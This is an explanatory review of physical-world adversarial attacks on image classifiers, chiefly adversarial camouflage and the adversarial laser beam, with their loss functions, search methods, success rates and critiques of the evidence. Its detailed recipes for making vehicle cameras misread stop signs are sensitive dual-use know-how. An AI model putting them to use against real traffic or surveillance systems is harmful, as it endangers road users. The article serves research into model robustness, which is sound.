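# Adversarial camouflage (2020) and the adversarial laser beam (2021): physical-world attacks by Ma Xingjun, Duan Ranjie and colleagues

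## Attacking an image classifier through its camera: the problem before 2020, and who wrote the two papers

Adversarial camouflage (AdvCam) and the adversarial laser beam (AdvLB) are attacks that make an image-recognition system give a wrong answer by changing the scene in front of its camera. Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, disguised a printed attack pattern as something ordinary, such as stains on a road sign. Duan, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Laser Beam*, used a laser pointer instead of a printed pattern. Both papers appeared at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, with Duan Ranjie as first author. Since about 2016, researchers had been finding that faint changes that work well in an image file tend to stop working once the image is printed and photographed. Both papers respond to this problem.

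### Attacks on the image file

An image classifier takes in a picture as a grid of numbers and outputs a probability for every label on a fixed list. Its answer is the label with the highest probability. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues gave the classifier VGG16 a photograph of a banana on a table, and it output "banana" at 97%. When they put a printed sticker on the table and took another photograph, it output "toaster" at 99%. The probabilities have to add up to one whatever the picture shows, so a high probability doesn't guarantee that the label is right.

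An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gives a wrong output. In the most studied version, called a digital attack, the attacker edits the image file itself and keeps the edit too faint for a person to see, usually by capping how far any single colour value may move. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a cap of 16/255 lets the attacker change every pixel, but only by shifting each colour value at most 16 steps up or down.

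The standard attack under such a cap is projected gradient descent (PGD), which owes its standing largely to Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. It needs a loss, meaning a number that grows as the model puts less probability on the correct label. The gradient of the loss gives, for each colour value, the direction in which a small change makes the loss bigger. PGD moves every value one small step in its own direction, pulls back any value that has gone past the cap, and repeats:

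$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $y$ is the correct label, $\theta$ is the model's internal parameters, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ pulls the image back within the cap. For a handful of images, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points within the cap, and the final losses for each image were close together. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, which is a good reason to test a defence against PGD first. They defended models by training them on PGD's output. This helped a lot, but on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, the defended model still classified only 46% of the attacked images correctly.

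PGD as written above is an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label. A targeted attack is harder because it must produce one particular wrong label, such as a speed limit for a stop sign. What the attacker knows also matters. In *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, a survey of more than 150 papers, Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022) distinguish three levels of knowledge. A white-box attacker has the model's structure and all its parameters, and can therefore compute the gradient that PGD needs. A grey-box attacker knows the structure but not the parameters. A black-box attacker can only submit images and read the outputs. Attackers without the parameters often build the attack on a substitute model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the real model.

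### What gets lost between print and camera

A digital attack assumes that the attacker can give the classifier an image file. This is mostly unrealistic against a car or a surveillance camera, because the camera passes its pictures straight to the classifier. In a physical-world attack, the attacker has to change the scene instead, by computing a pattern, manufacturing it and waiting for a camera to record it.

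Printing and photographing an image can erase small changes made to it. Printers reproduce colours only approximately, and a camera sensor may not register a difference of a few intensity levels. Distance, angle and lighting alter the whole image further. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) also noted that digital attacks change the whole picture, including the background, while someone attacking a real road sign can't alter what is behind it.

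The earliest evidence that adversarial images could fool a classifier through a camera came in 2016, when Alexey Kurakin and colleagues printed some, photographed them with a phone and found that a large fraction still got wrong labels. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues pointed out that the phone had faced the page almost squarely. Examples made by the standard methods stopped working reliably once the viewpoint and the light varied.

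Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, later repeated the printing experiment on a small scale, with six images, an office laser printer and a handheld phone. The classifier got five of the six unaltered prints right. With PGD at 4/255, it got none of the altered digital files right, but it got three of the six right after they were printed. At 16/255, it still got two of the prints right.

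The print tests in the AdvCam paper were harsher, since Duan and colleagues wanted specific wrong labels and took their photographs from various angles and distances. They tried PGD at 16/255, 32/255, 64/255 and 128/255. To get a tree-bark pattern labelled "street sign", they needed 128/255, which lets each colour value move by half its full range and is plainly visible. Even at that level, they failed to get a jersey labelled "Irish terrier".

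Before 2020, the working rule was that physical-world attacks need large, visible patterns. Xu and colleagues have since shown that this rule has exceptions. They included a real printer and camera in the optimisation. At each step, they printed the current image, photographed it, computed the loss from the photograph, and updated the file as though printing and photographing had changed nothing. This works because brightening a pixel in the file also brightens it in the photograph, so the update goes in the right direction even when its size is off. After twelve steps with changes capped at 4/255, the classifier misclassified all six printed images.

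It is a counterexample, but a narrow one. The attack was white-box and untargeted, the same printer and phone were used to build and test it, and the sheets carried markers that let software straighten and crop each photograph. The old rule still seems roughly right for a sign filmed from a moving car.

### Attacks that survive the camera

Athalye and colleagues dealt with the changing viewpoint by no longer attacking a single picture. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), attacks a whole range of views at once. At each step a program draws random transformations $t$ (rotation, rescaling, brightness, noise), applies them to the current image $x'$, and adjusts $x'$ to maximise

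$$\mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\log P(y_{\text{target}} \mid t(x')) - \lambda\, d(t(x'), t(x))\right]$$

The first term is the log-probability of the wrong label the attacker wants, averaged over the views. The second is a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, for looking different from the original $x$. For a solid object, each transformation renders the object in a random pose, and the program optimises the texture on its surface.

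Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a texture made this way and photographed it 100 times from many viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, a turtle in 2, and something else in 16. A baseball designed to be classified as an espresso was labelled as one in 59 of 100 photographs. They also reported that an attack generally needs a larger change to survive a wider range of views.

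Brown and colleagues did not try to hide their toaster sticker. They used a variant of EOT to train one patch over many photographs, at random positions, sizes and rotations, so that an attacker could use it without knowing anything about the scene beforehand. They argue that the patch works because a classifier has to choose one label for a picture with several things in it, and the patch is a stronger cue for "toaster" than real objects are for their own labels. Their control experiment is consistent with this explanation, since an ordinary picture of a toaster, pasted in at the same sizes, was far less effective than the patch.

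The patch transferred less well to a phone app whose model Brown and colleagues had not trained against, where it had some effect only when it filled a significant part of the image. They also argued that the attack could go undetected, because many systems run with nobody checking each input and people who do notice the sticker may take it for art. That seems fair for an unattended camera but less convincing for a road sign that somebody maintains.

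Eykholt and colleagues tried to regain some of the stealth. Their method, robust physical perturbations (RP2), confines the pattern to stickers on the sign and shapes them like graffiti, which people often see on signs and ignore. It penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. They optimised over real photographs of signs as well as simulated views, arguing that simulation alone, as in EOT, can miss physical effects.

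Black and white stickers on a real stop sign made the classifier output "Speed Limit 45" from all 15 stationary camera positions, and in 84.8% of the frames sampled as a car drove toward the sign at 20 miles per hour or less.

Eykholt and colleagues got these figures on a classifier they had built themselves for 17 kinds of American sign. They had full access to it, and they cropped the sign out of every image by hand. When they cropped partly at random, the targeted success rate averaged 70%. Some of the successes were also narrow. From five feet away at 45 degrees, the classifier gave "Speed Limit 45" 37% and "Stop" 31%. The tests also didn't include finding the sign in the frame, which a car has to do before it can classify the sign.

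Wei and colleagues describe a trilemma. A physical-world attack should be effective (the model's output is wrong), stealthy (nobody notices it before it has worked) and robust (it keeps working across scenes, viewpoints and models), but existing methods usually trade one of these for another. PGD with a small perturbation limit is effective and stealthy in a digital image but not robust once the image is printed. The toaster patch works in almost any scene but is very conspicuous. In the laser paper, Duan and colleagues describe a compromise between stealthiness and strength. They add that a sticker has to stay in public view until its target comes past, which gives people a long time to notice it.

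By 2020, the attacks that worked mostly lacked stealth. AdvCam can use a large pattern as long as it looks like it belongs on the object, while AdvLB leaves nothing on the object and its laser beam needs to be visible only for a moment.

### Who wrote the two papers

Ma Xingjun co-wrote only one of the two papers, the one on AdvCam, though people sometimes credit Ma with both methods. Duan Ranjie, Ma Xingjun, Wang Yisen, James Bailey, A. K. Qin and Yang Yun wrote the AdvCam paper. Duan, Qin and Yang were at Swinburne University of Technology, Ma and Bailey at the University of Melbourne, and Wang at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Ma was the corresponding author and is now at Fudan University.

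The CVPR proceedings list the laser paper's authors as Duan Ranjie, Mao Xiaofeng, A. K. Qin, Chen Yuefeng, Ye Shaokai, He Yuan and Yang Yun. Mao, Chen and He worked at Alibaba and Ye at EPFL in Switzerland. Duan, still at Swinburne, did the work as an intern at Alibaba. Duan, Qin and Yang, all from Swinburne, are on both papers, but Ma is not listed on the laser paper. ML Anthology's *Ma, Xingjun*, a list of Ma's conference papers, includes AdvCam under 2020 but not the laser paper. Attributing the laser paper to Ma is an understandable mistake, since Duan is first author of both papers and has since worked with Ma on the safety of language models, as dblp's *Xingjun Ma* records.

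## AdvCam, 2020: hiding a printed attack in a natural style

In AdvCam, Duan and colleagues replaced PGD's cap on how much a colour value may change with a requirement that the pattern look like something people expect on that surface, such as rust on a sign or bark on a tree. The attacker supplies a photograph of the object, a photograph of the chosen style, an outline of the area to change and a wrong label for the classifier to output. A program computes the pattern, and the attacker prints it.

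### The loss

The program changes the image $x'$ step by step so as to make a single number smaller:

$$L = (L_s + L_c + L_m) + \lambda L_{adv}$$

The terms in brackets measure flaws in the image's appearance. The style loss $L_s$ is large if the image doesn't match the chosen style, the content loss $L_c$ is large if it no longer shows the original object, and the smoothness loss $L_m$ is large if neighbouring pixels differ sharply. The adversarial loss $L_{adv}$ is large if the classifier doesn't give the label that the attacker wants. The weight $\lambda$ sets how important it is to fool the classifier relative to looking natural. Duan and colleagues kept the other settings fixed and raised $\lambda$ from 1,000 towards 10,000 until the attack worked.

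The style loss comes from neural style transfer, a technique for redrawing a photograph in the style of another picture. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge introduced it in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (2015), where they redrew a view of the Tübingen riverfront in the style of paintings such as Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. Their method uses the internal layers of a network trained to recognise objects. Each layer contains filters, and each filter responds to one visual feature, such as an edge or a colour in the early layers and something more complex in the later ones. Running a filter over an image produces a map of where its feature occurs and how strongly.

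Comparing the maps of two images position by position shows whether the same things are in the same places, which Gatys and colleagues call content. For style, they threw the positions away and kept only a record of which features occur together. This record is the Gram matrix. If $F_{ik}$ is the response of filter $i$ at position $k$, the entry for filters $i$ and $j$ is

$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}$$

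Take a layer with only two filters, one for brown and one for vertical lines, and an image with only four positions. Suppose that brown and vertical lines both occur at the first two positions and nowhere else. Both maps are then (1, 1, 0, 0), and every entry of the Gram matrix is 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2. If both features move to the last two positions, the maps become (0, 0, 1, 1) but the Gram matrix stays the same. If only the lines move, brown and lines never coincide, and the entries that pair them drop to zero:

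$$G_{\text{together}} = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 2\\ 2 & 2\end{pmatrix} \qquad G_{\text{apart}} = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 0\\ 0 & 2\end{pmatrix}$$

Both images contain equal amounts of brown and of vertical lines, but only the one with the features together looks anything like bark. The style loss adds up the squared differences between the entries, which here come to 2² + 2² = 8. For real images, the program does this at several layers $l$, comparing $x'$ with the style photograph $x^s$:

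$$L_s = \sum_l \left\| G(F_l(x^s)) - G(F_l(x')) \right\|_2^2$$

Because the Gram matrix leaves out position, many different images have nearly the same one. The program can therefore choose, from many convincing bark textures, one that the classifier labels "street sign". This freedom makes the camouflage possible, but it has limits. Gatys and colleagues pointed out that usually no image perfectly matches one picture's content and another's style, so ordinary style transfer is already a compromise. AdvCam also requires the image to fool the classifier, which makes it harder to match either the content or the style.

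The content loss compares the maps of $x'$ with those of the original photograph directly, positions included. Duan and colleagues treat it as optional, since a small blank area has no content worth preserving. The smoothness loss compares each pixel $p$ with two of its neighbours. If $D_p$ is its difference from the pixel below and $R_p$ its difference from the pixel to the right, the loss is

$$L_m = \sum_p \sqrt{D_p^2 + R_p^2}$$

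They recommend it especially for printed attacks, because smooth patterns tend to hold up better when photographed. The adversarial loss for a targeted attack is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the target label. It falls from 4.6 at a probability of 1% to 0.7 at 50% and 0.01 at 99%.

Duan and colleagues followed the style transfer method in *Deep Photo Style Transfer* (2017), by Luan, Paris and colleagues, who took style from five layers of the network VGG-19 and content from one. But Duan and colleagues also write that they use every convolutional layer for style, so it isn't clear which layers they used. Luan and colleagues found that plain style transfer makes photographs look like paintings, with wiggly lines instead of straight edges, and added a term to the loss to prevent this. The AdvCam loss has no such term, which probably matters little for bark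 or stains but more for styles with straight edges.

### The mask and the physical step

The attacker's outline becomes a mask marking the pixels the program may change. After every step, the program restores the original photograph everywhere else. The marked area can be part of the object or part of the background.

For printed attacks, Duan and colleagues had the program rotate and resize the image, shift its colours to imitate a change of lighting, and set it against a background photographed in the real world. This resembles EOT, the method that Athalye and colleagues used for their turtle. But EOT averages over the simulated views, whereas AdvCam works on the view in which the attack does worst:

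$$\min_{x'}\; (L_s + L_c + L_m) + \max_{T}\, \lambda L_{adv}(o + T(x'))$$

Here $T$ is one combination of rotation, resizing and colour shift, and $o$ is the background.

Ranking patterns by their average loss across views can give a different winner than ranking them by their worst loss. For example, a classifier might give the attacker's target label a probability of 82% in three of four views of pattern A and 11% in the fourth, but 41% in all four views of pattern B. Pattern A has the lower average adversarial loss, at 0.7 against 0.9 for B. AdvCam's rule would still favour B, because A's worst loss is 2.2 and B's is 0.9.

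The worst case seems the better choice if the attack has to keep working while a camera moves past. But one extreme view, which a real camera might rarely record, can dominate the computation. A program can also find the worst case only among the views it has tried, so the attack may still fail from others.

### Tests on image files

Duan and colleagues tested AdvCam on photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection of labeled images. They computed each attack on one VGG-19 network and then tried it on a second, separately trained VGG-19. This grey-box test is harder than attacking the network that supplied the gradients, but it should be much easier than attacking a network of unknown design.

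They used 2,000 images to measure how the success rate depends on $\lambda$ and on the size of the marked area. Raising $\lambda$ with the area fixed increased the success rate by up to 20%, and enlarging the area with $\lambda$ fixed increased it by up to 40%. Untargeted attacks succeeded much more easily than targeted ones.

Both adjustments make the attack easier to notice. A higher $\lambda$ lets the program trade style for attack strength, and a larger area gives people more to look at. Area had the bigger effect in these tests, which is a problem for anyone attacking a small object such as a road sign, where lettering takes up some of the limited surface.

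An attacker can sometimes get around this by altering something near the object instead of the object itself. In one digital example, Duan and colleagues changed only the price tag in a photograph of a revolver, and the classifier labelled the picture "toilet tissue". The tag was probably a stronger cue than the gun, which is the explanation Brown and colleagues gave for their toaster sticker. A price tag hides the attack well because people expect to see print on it. But an off-target attack requires some control over what appears near the object, which someone attacking a road sign usually lacks.

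### The human study

To measure stealthiness, Duan and colleagues showed people adversarial images one at a time and asked whether each looked natural and realistic. They collected 1,953 judgements from 130 participants, who called AdvCam's images natural 80.7% of the time, PGD's 77.3% and the adversarial patch's 19.0%.

The gap between AdvCam and the patch is enormous, and no reasonable allowance for chance would close it. The 3.4-point gap between AdvCam and PGD is another matter. If the judgements divided evenly among the three attacks, each attack received 651. The standard error of a percentage, meaning its typical chance variation from one sample to the next, is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For the difference between two percentages, the squared errors add:

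$$\sqrt{\frac{0.807 \times 0.193}{651} + \frac{0.773 \times 0.227}{651}} \approx 0.023$$

The gap is 3.4 points, or 1.5 times its standard error of about 2.3 points. If people found the two kinds of image equally natural, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance about 13% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from AdvCam being about 1 point worse than PGD to about 8 points better. Duan and colleagues print a ± figure beside each percentage without defining it, but these figures are about the size of one standard error and lead to the same conclusion.

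This calculation treats the judgements as independent, but each participant gave about 15 of them, so they weren't entirely independent and the margin is approximate. Finding a real advantage over PGD in these data would take a more careful analysis of the individual answers.

Even a tie with PGD would be a good result for AdvCam, because AdvCam's changes can be large enough to survive printing. But the participants judged image files rather than photographs of printed patterns, so the study doesn't show how natural AdvCam looks on a real object.

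Duan and colleagues also removed the failed attacks before the study. This is defensible, because an image that doesn't fool the classifier is no use to an attacker, however natural it looks. But an attack that fails even at the highest strength has met a difficult image, and a pattern strong enough to succeed there might have looked worse. Removing the failures also left each method with a different set of images, so the participants weren't comparing the three attacks on exactly the same photographs.

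The more serious gap in the design is that nobody rated unaltered photographs, which makes the 80.7% hard to interpret. People asked to spot unnatural images may well reject some ordinary ones. If they had called 82% of untouched photographs natural, AdvCam's images would have done almost as well, but if they had called 98% natural, the attack would have made about one AdvCam image in six look unnatural.

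*SemanticAdv* (2019), an attack that edits attributes of an image, had already made this kind of comparison in its user study. Participants saw each adversarial image next to its original and picked the adversarial one as the reasonable-looking image in about 39% of trials, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the two apart. Later studies have often also included a control. Participants rated ordinary car paint alongside the camouflage in *CNCA* (2024), and real traffic signs alongside the altered ones in *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025), an attack that imitates natural damage.

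### The printed trials

For the physical-world tests, Duan and colleagues photographed an object with a phone, computed the pattern, printed it and put the print on the object or in its place. They then took 20 photographs with the same phone from various angles and distances. They describe three trials:

| What the camera saw | Label the attack aimed for |
|---|---|
| A tree-bark texture | "street sign" |
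| A jersey with a Pikachu logo that contained the attack | "Irish terrier" |
| A street sign, camouflaged in three different styles | "barbershop" |

AdvCam produced the intended label in all three trials, including the bark and jersey trials, where PGD needed a glaring pattern or failed altogether. The bark trial also shows a different threat from a misread stop sign, because a car that reacts to a sign where there is only a tree could brake or turn for no reason. Duan and colleagues mention self-driving cars as a possible target.

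The main text gives no overall success rate for the printed attacks. It shows photographs that fooled the classifier, but a reader can't tell what share of all the photographs taken did so. The CVPR page for the paper lists no supplementary file that might contain the count. Earlier work by Athalye and colleagues and by Eykholt and colleagues had set a higher standard by reporting success rates for physical tests.

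The printed trials show that a camouflaged pattern can survive printing and produce a specific wrong label in at least some photographs, but they are weak evidence of how often this would happen. The frequency matters because a car's camera captures a sign in many successive frames, so a pattern that works in a quarter of photographs is much less dangerous than one that works in nearly all of them. The same phone also took both the original picture and the test pictures, so the trials don't show how well the patterns would work with another camera.

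### The privacy use and the stated limits

Duan and colleagues present AdvCam partly as a protective tool. The jersey trial represents someone who wants to avoid recognition by a camera and can wear a logo that looks like ordinary fashion instead of a garish patch that attracts attention. But the trial only shows that a classifier mislabeled a jersey. A surveillance system that detects people or faces might not depend on the jersey's label, and the wearer would seldom know which model the system used.

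They state three limits. One is that the attacker has to choose the area and the style by hand, which they hoped to automate with software that divides a picture into its objects. This limit matters because much of the stealth comes from that choice. Rust suits a metal sign, for example, but would look odd on a jersey. AdvCam's results therefore also depend on the taste of whoever sets it up.

AdvCam also attacks only classification, and Duan and colleagues left object detection for later. A detector has to find the objects in a scene as well as name them. Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, ran AdvCam against detectors and found a modest effect. On everyday photographs, it lowered the detection score of the Faster R-CNN model from 85.6% to about 65%, while their own method, designed for detectors, lowered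 it to about 16%. The comparison isn't quite fair because AdvCam wasn't designed for detection, but it does suggest that the 2020 results don't carry over to detectors without substantial changes.

Duan and colleagues propose no defence. The obvious candidate in 2020 was to train models on PGD's output, as Mądry and colleagues had done, but that training prepares a model for changes kept below a small limit, and AdvCam does not limit the size of its changes. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), which studied attacks that alter an image's texture and colours, had concluded that such attacks are generally harder to defend against.

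## The adversarial laser beam, 2021, and the laser attacks that followed

An AdvCam attacker has to print a pattern and put it in the scene. AdvLB, which Duan developed with a largely different team, requires neither step. Duan and colleagues used a program to draw simulated laser beams on a photograph until one made the classifier give a wrong label, then reproduced that beam with a laser pointer.

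Duan, Ma and colleagues concede that a bright streak across an object may be less stealthy than AdvCam's camouflage. They rely on the beam being too brief for people to notice, but they ran no human study. Anyone looking at the object while the laser is on would see the beam.

### Five numbers and a search

The simulated beam is a coloured line described by five numbers:

$$\theta = (\lambda, r, b, w, \alpha)$$

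The wavelength $\lambda$ sets the colour, from violet at 380 nanometres to red at 750. The angle $r$ and the intercept $b$ place the line at $y = \tan(r)\,x + b$. The width $w$ and the intensity $\alpha$ set how thick and how bright it is, and the line fades along its length. The program turns the beam into a layer of colour values $l_\theta$, adds it to the photograph $x$ and cuts off anything above the maximum:

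$$x_\theta = \mathrm{clip}(x + l_\theta)$$

A laser beam can only brighten a pixel, because it adds light. With a maximum of 255, a red value of 60 can rise by 195, while a value of 230 can rise by only 25. This is one reason to expect a laser to have less effect in a bright scene.

AdvLB looks for the beam that minimises $f_y(x_\theta)$, the classifier's confidence in the correct label $y$. It changes the beam slightly at random and keeps each change that lowers this confidence, so unlike PGD it needs no gradient.

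Suppose, with invented numbers, that the photograph shows a street sign, the current beam is tilted at 40 degrees, and the classifier labels the image "street sign" with 62% confidence. The program randomly picks one of the beam's five numbers and a step size, say the angle and 5 degrees. At 45 degrees the confidence rises to 66%, so the program rejects that beam. At 35 degrees it falls to 48%, so the program keeps that beam and continues from there, perhaps changing the colour next. The search ends when another label overtakes "street sign" or the program reaches its step limit.

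A search like this can get stuck on a beam that no small change improves, even though a very different beam would work. Duan and colleagues therefore restarted the search from new random beams, up to 200 times per image.

The attack is black-box, but it needs hundreds of confidence scores, which a passing car doesn't provide. A real attacker would probably depend on transfer from another model, which Duan and colleagues didn't test, since they ran every experiment on the ResNet50 design. Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026), in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, list AdvLB as not transferable in a comparison with their own infrared attack, though they didn't run AdvLB themselves.

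### Results on image files

Duan and colleagues tested AdvLB on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that ResNet50 classified correctly. The attack found a beam that changed the label for 95.1% of them, using 834 queries on average.

Much of the attack's success depended on restarts. A single start succeeded on 72.8% of the images, 50 starts on 89.6%, 100 on 92.2% and 200 on 95.1%. If every start had a 72.8% chance on every image, two starts would have reached 92.6%. It took more than 100, so some images are much harder to attack with a beam than others.

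They also tried beams without any search, adding the same one to 1,000 images. The success rate was 34.03% at 380 nanometres, 48.01% at 480, 58.93% at 580 (yellow) and 44.10% at 680. Duan and colleagues conclude that beams have a universal effect on different images. The figures are probably too high, because the paper describes these images as randomly collected rather than correctly classified, so the model's ordinary mistakes may count as successes.

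In a later experiment, their standard ResNet50 classified 78.19% of unaltered images correctly, so it got about 22% wrong with no laser. If all those mistakes counted as successes, the yellow beam fooled the model on about 47% of the images it would otherwise have got right, and the 380-nanometre beam on about 16%. In their test of beam width, a beam one pixel wide had a success rate of 30.80%. On the same assumptions, it fooled the model on about 11% of the images it would otherwise have got right.

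Even 47% is high for a beam chosen without looking at the image. A test of beam position avoids the problem by using 100 images that the model classified correctly. The success rate varied greatly with the beam's angle and intercept, and beams across the centre tended to work best.

### Why the classifier gets it wrong

Duan and colleagues describe two kinds of error. In one, the beam's colour combines with the object to form a new cue. The classifier labelled a king snake under a yellow beam "corn", and the snake's scales look a bit like kernels. It labelled a hedgehog under a 400-nanometre beam "cardoon", a plant with spiny purple-blue flowers.

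In the second kind of error, the beam itself resembles a class. When they added beams of 650 to 740 nanometres, the share of images labelled "volcano" rose from 0.11% to 2.14%. With beams of 560 to 650 nanometres, the share with "candle" among the top five labels rose from 0.19% to 6.21%. (Their text attributes the candle result to a 380-nanometre beam, but that wavelength is violet, so the range in their table makes more sense.) Brown and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the toaster sticker.

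Both explanations seem right for the examples shown, but it isn't clear how many of the errors they explain, because Duan and colleagues don't count the errors of either kind. In each colour range, the label that gained the most accounted for only about 2% of the top predictions, so most of the errors must be spread over many other labels.

### With a real laser

An untargeted attack is harder to test in the physical world than a targeted one, because classifiers often mislabel ordinary photographs. Duan and colleagues therefore began with a controlled indoor test, using a banana, a conch and a stop sign against a black background. They photographed each object with a phone, searched for a beam in a colour they could produce, and reproduced it with a blue, green or red 5-milliwatt laser pointer.

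The attack worked every time. The classifier's top three labels were similar for the simulated and real beams. The match was slightly worse for the red beam, which the camera recorded poorly. This is good evidence that the simple simulation is accurate enough to be useful, at least in a dark setting with nothing else in view.

Duan, Ma and colleagues attacked a stop sign outdoors. Because nobody can reproduce an exact beam by hand, they searched over many rotated, shifted and noisy copies of the photograph for a range of angles that worked. The success rate was 77.43%.

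Duan and colleagues don't give the number of trials for either test. If the outdoor figure of 77.43% is a simple share of photographs, there were at least 226 of them, because no share of a smaller number rounds to 77.43%. A bigger problem is that they report no error rate for the same sign without the beam. The black background had dealt with this concern indoors, but some of the wrong labels outdoors may have had nothing to do with the laser.

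### Training against random beams

As a defence, Duan and colleagues trained a ResNet50 with random simulated beams on half of its training images. AdvLB's success rate fell from 95.1% to 77.2%, and the average number of queries rose from 834 to 2,576. The defence did not reduce measured accuracy on unaltered images, which rose from 78.19% to 78.40%. Duan and colleagues suggest that the extra light helps the model generalise, but a gain of 0.21 points in one trained model could easily be chance.

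Still, the attack works on three images in four, so the training doesn't help the defender much. This is probably because the training used random beams, whereas the attacker picks the worst one. Training on the worst beam at every step, as Mądry and colleagues did with PGD, would have taken too much computing time.

A similar experiment shows more directly that training a model to handle typical light does not make it safe from light chosen to fool it. In *Adversarial Neon Beam*, Hu, Shi and Li (2022) attacked classifiers with coloured discs of light from neon lamps, then trained a ResNet50 on 1.35 million images with simulated neon light. The trained model classified over 90% of neon-lit images correctly for most of the 27 colours they tried. But when they searched for neon light that would fool it, the attack still succeeded 70.7% of the time, down from 84.4%.

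### Daylight

Duan and colleagues present AdvLB as most useful in poor light. In *Adversarial Laser Spot* (2022), Hu, Wang and colleagues set out to make a laser attack work by day. Their method, AdvLS, replaces AdvLB's line with a group of small round spots. It uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate patterns, drops the weakest, and mixes and mutates the rest.

On image files, AdvLS succeeded less often than AdvLB but needed far fewer queries. Its success rate was 75.8% with randomly coloured spots, using an average of 238 queries, and 87.7% with green spots, using an average of 143. Outdoors, Hu and colleagues aimed ten green laser pointers at a stop sign in daylight. They report success rates of 80.56% from straight ahead, 77.78% from 30 degrees to the side and 41.67% from 45 degrees.

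They compare the 80.56% with AdvLB's 77.4%, taken from the 2021 paper, and conclude that AdvLS is significantly more robust. The data don't support this. Their 108 outdoor photographs work out at 36 per angle, so 80.56% is 29 out of 36, with a standard error of nearly 7 points. They also list AdvLB's figure under the straight-ahead view, although Duan and colleagues' text gives no angle. Over all three angles, AdvLS succeeded in 72 of 108 photographs, or 67%.

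The daylight result seems to be real progress, but Hu and colleagues give no light measurements, so it is unclear how bright the day was. They also write that earlier light attacks fail completely in daytime, but they did not test AdvLB in those conditions. The spots may be less conspicuous than a beam, but the ten pointers and ten tripods used to project them are easy to notice.

AdvLS transferred unevenly between models. All 29 straight-ahead photographs that fooled ResNet50 also fooled the closely related ResNet101, but only 3 fooled Inception V3. This is a serious weakness for an attacker who doesn't know which model a car uses.

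The neon lamps gave similar results, with an outdoor success rate of 81.82% over 132 photographs. The rate was 100% from straight ahead and from 30 degrees, but 33.3% from 45 degrees. Here too, Hu and colleagues copied AdvLB's results instead of repeating the experiment. They also write that AdvLB cannot attack from various angles, but their only basis for this was a lack of published figures. The general method of describing a light with a few numbers and searching over them has since spread, including to vision-language models in Zhao, Hu and colleagues' *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026).

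### Moving scenes

AdvLB struggles in a dynamic environment, which is the weakness Duan and colleagues admit most plainly. The search finds a beam for one view of the object, but the view from a moving car keeps changing.

Sun, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Embodied Laser Attack*, tried to adjust the beam as the car approaches. In their design, a fixed sensor tracks the car, and a small neural network uses the car's position to estimate how the sign looks to the car's camera. A second program, trained by trial and error, then picks the beam's slope, width and colour. Almost all the computation happens before the attack, so each decision takes a fraction of a second.

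Unlike either of the papers by Hu and colleagues, this one includes a new test of AdvLB. Sun and colleagues used CARLA, a driving simulator, and a version of Inception V3 that classified every unaltered test frame correctly, which rules out ordinary mistakes as an explanation. They allowed each attack to put light only on the sign:

| Attack | "30" sign | "60" sign | "90" sign | Stop sign | Average time |
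|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvLB | 7% | 1% | 15% | 6% | 7 to 19 seconds |
| AdvLS | 5% | 0% | 17% | 1% | 0.5 to 2.8 seconds |
| Embodied Laser Attack | 60% | 33% | 76% | 40% | 0.1 to 0.2 seconds |

AdvLB's results are very poor. In a separate test, beams with random settings succeeded 0% to 13% of the time, so AdvLB's search seems to have helped very little once the view began to change.

This result is compatible with the 95.1% from 2021 because the task was much harder. AdvLB's beam could originally cross the whole picture, but here it had to stay on the sign. The classifier was also designed specifically for traffic signs, while the ImageNet model chooses among 1,000 labels, many of them easy to confuse. But the newer figures are more informative about the case that makes the attack worrying, a sign seen from a moving car.

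Sun and colleagues also combined AdvLB with EOT. Against three classifiers that neither attack had trained on, this version averaged about 19% over the four signs, compared with about 50% for the adaptive attack. The comparison somewhat favours their method, since they let EOT use only a tenth of the training data, but their explanation for EOT's weakness is convincing. A beam has only a few settings to adjust, whereas a printed patch has thousands of pixels, which makes it possible to find one pattern that works from many views.

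Sun and colleagues provide little physical evidence. For safety reasons, one person held a stop sign while another walked towards it with a camera, and the researchers then added the beam to the videos. The success rate was between 44% and 68%, highest at night. They didn't use a real laser, so it is unknown whether real equipment could track a car and keep up with the program's decisions.

### Distance

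Duan and colleagues write that AdvLB can attack an object from a long distance, but give no measurements. *L-HAWK*, a later attack that Liu, Liu and colleagues presented at the security conference NDSS in 2025, reached 50 metres by pointing the laser at the camera instead of the object.

Many digital cameras record a picture one row of pixels at a time. A laser that pulses in time with this process hits the sensor while only some rows are being recorded, which leaves a coloured stripe across the picture. L-HAWK combines the stripe with a printed patch near the road. The patch is designed to fool the model only when the stripe covers it, so an attacker could target a single car without affecting others.

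Unlike AdvLB, this attack leaves something in the scene, and it assumes the attacker knows the camera model and preferably the vision model. But it works against object detectors and achieves specific effects, such as hiding a stop sign or making one appear where there is none.

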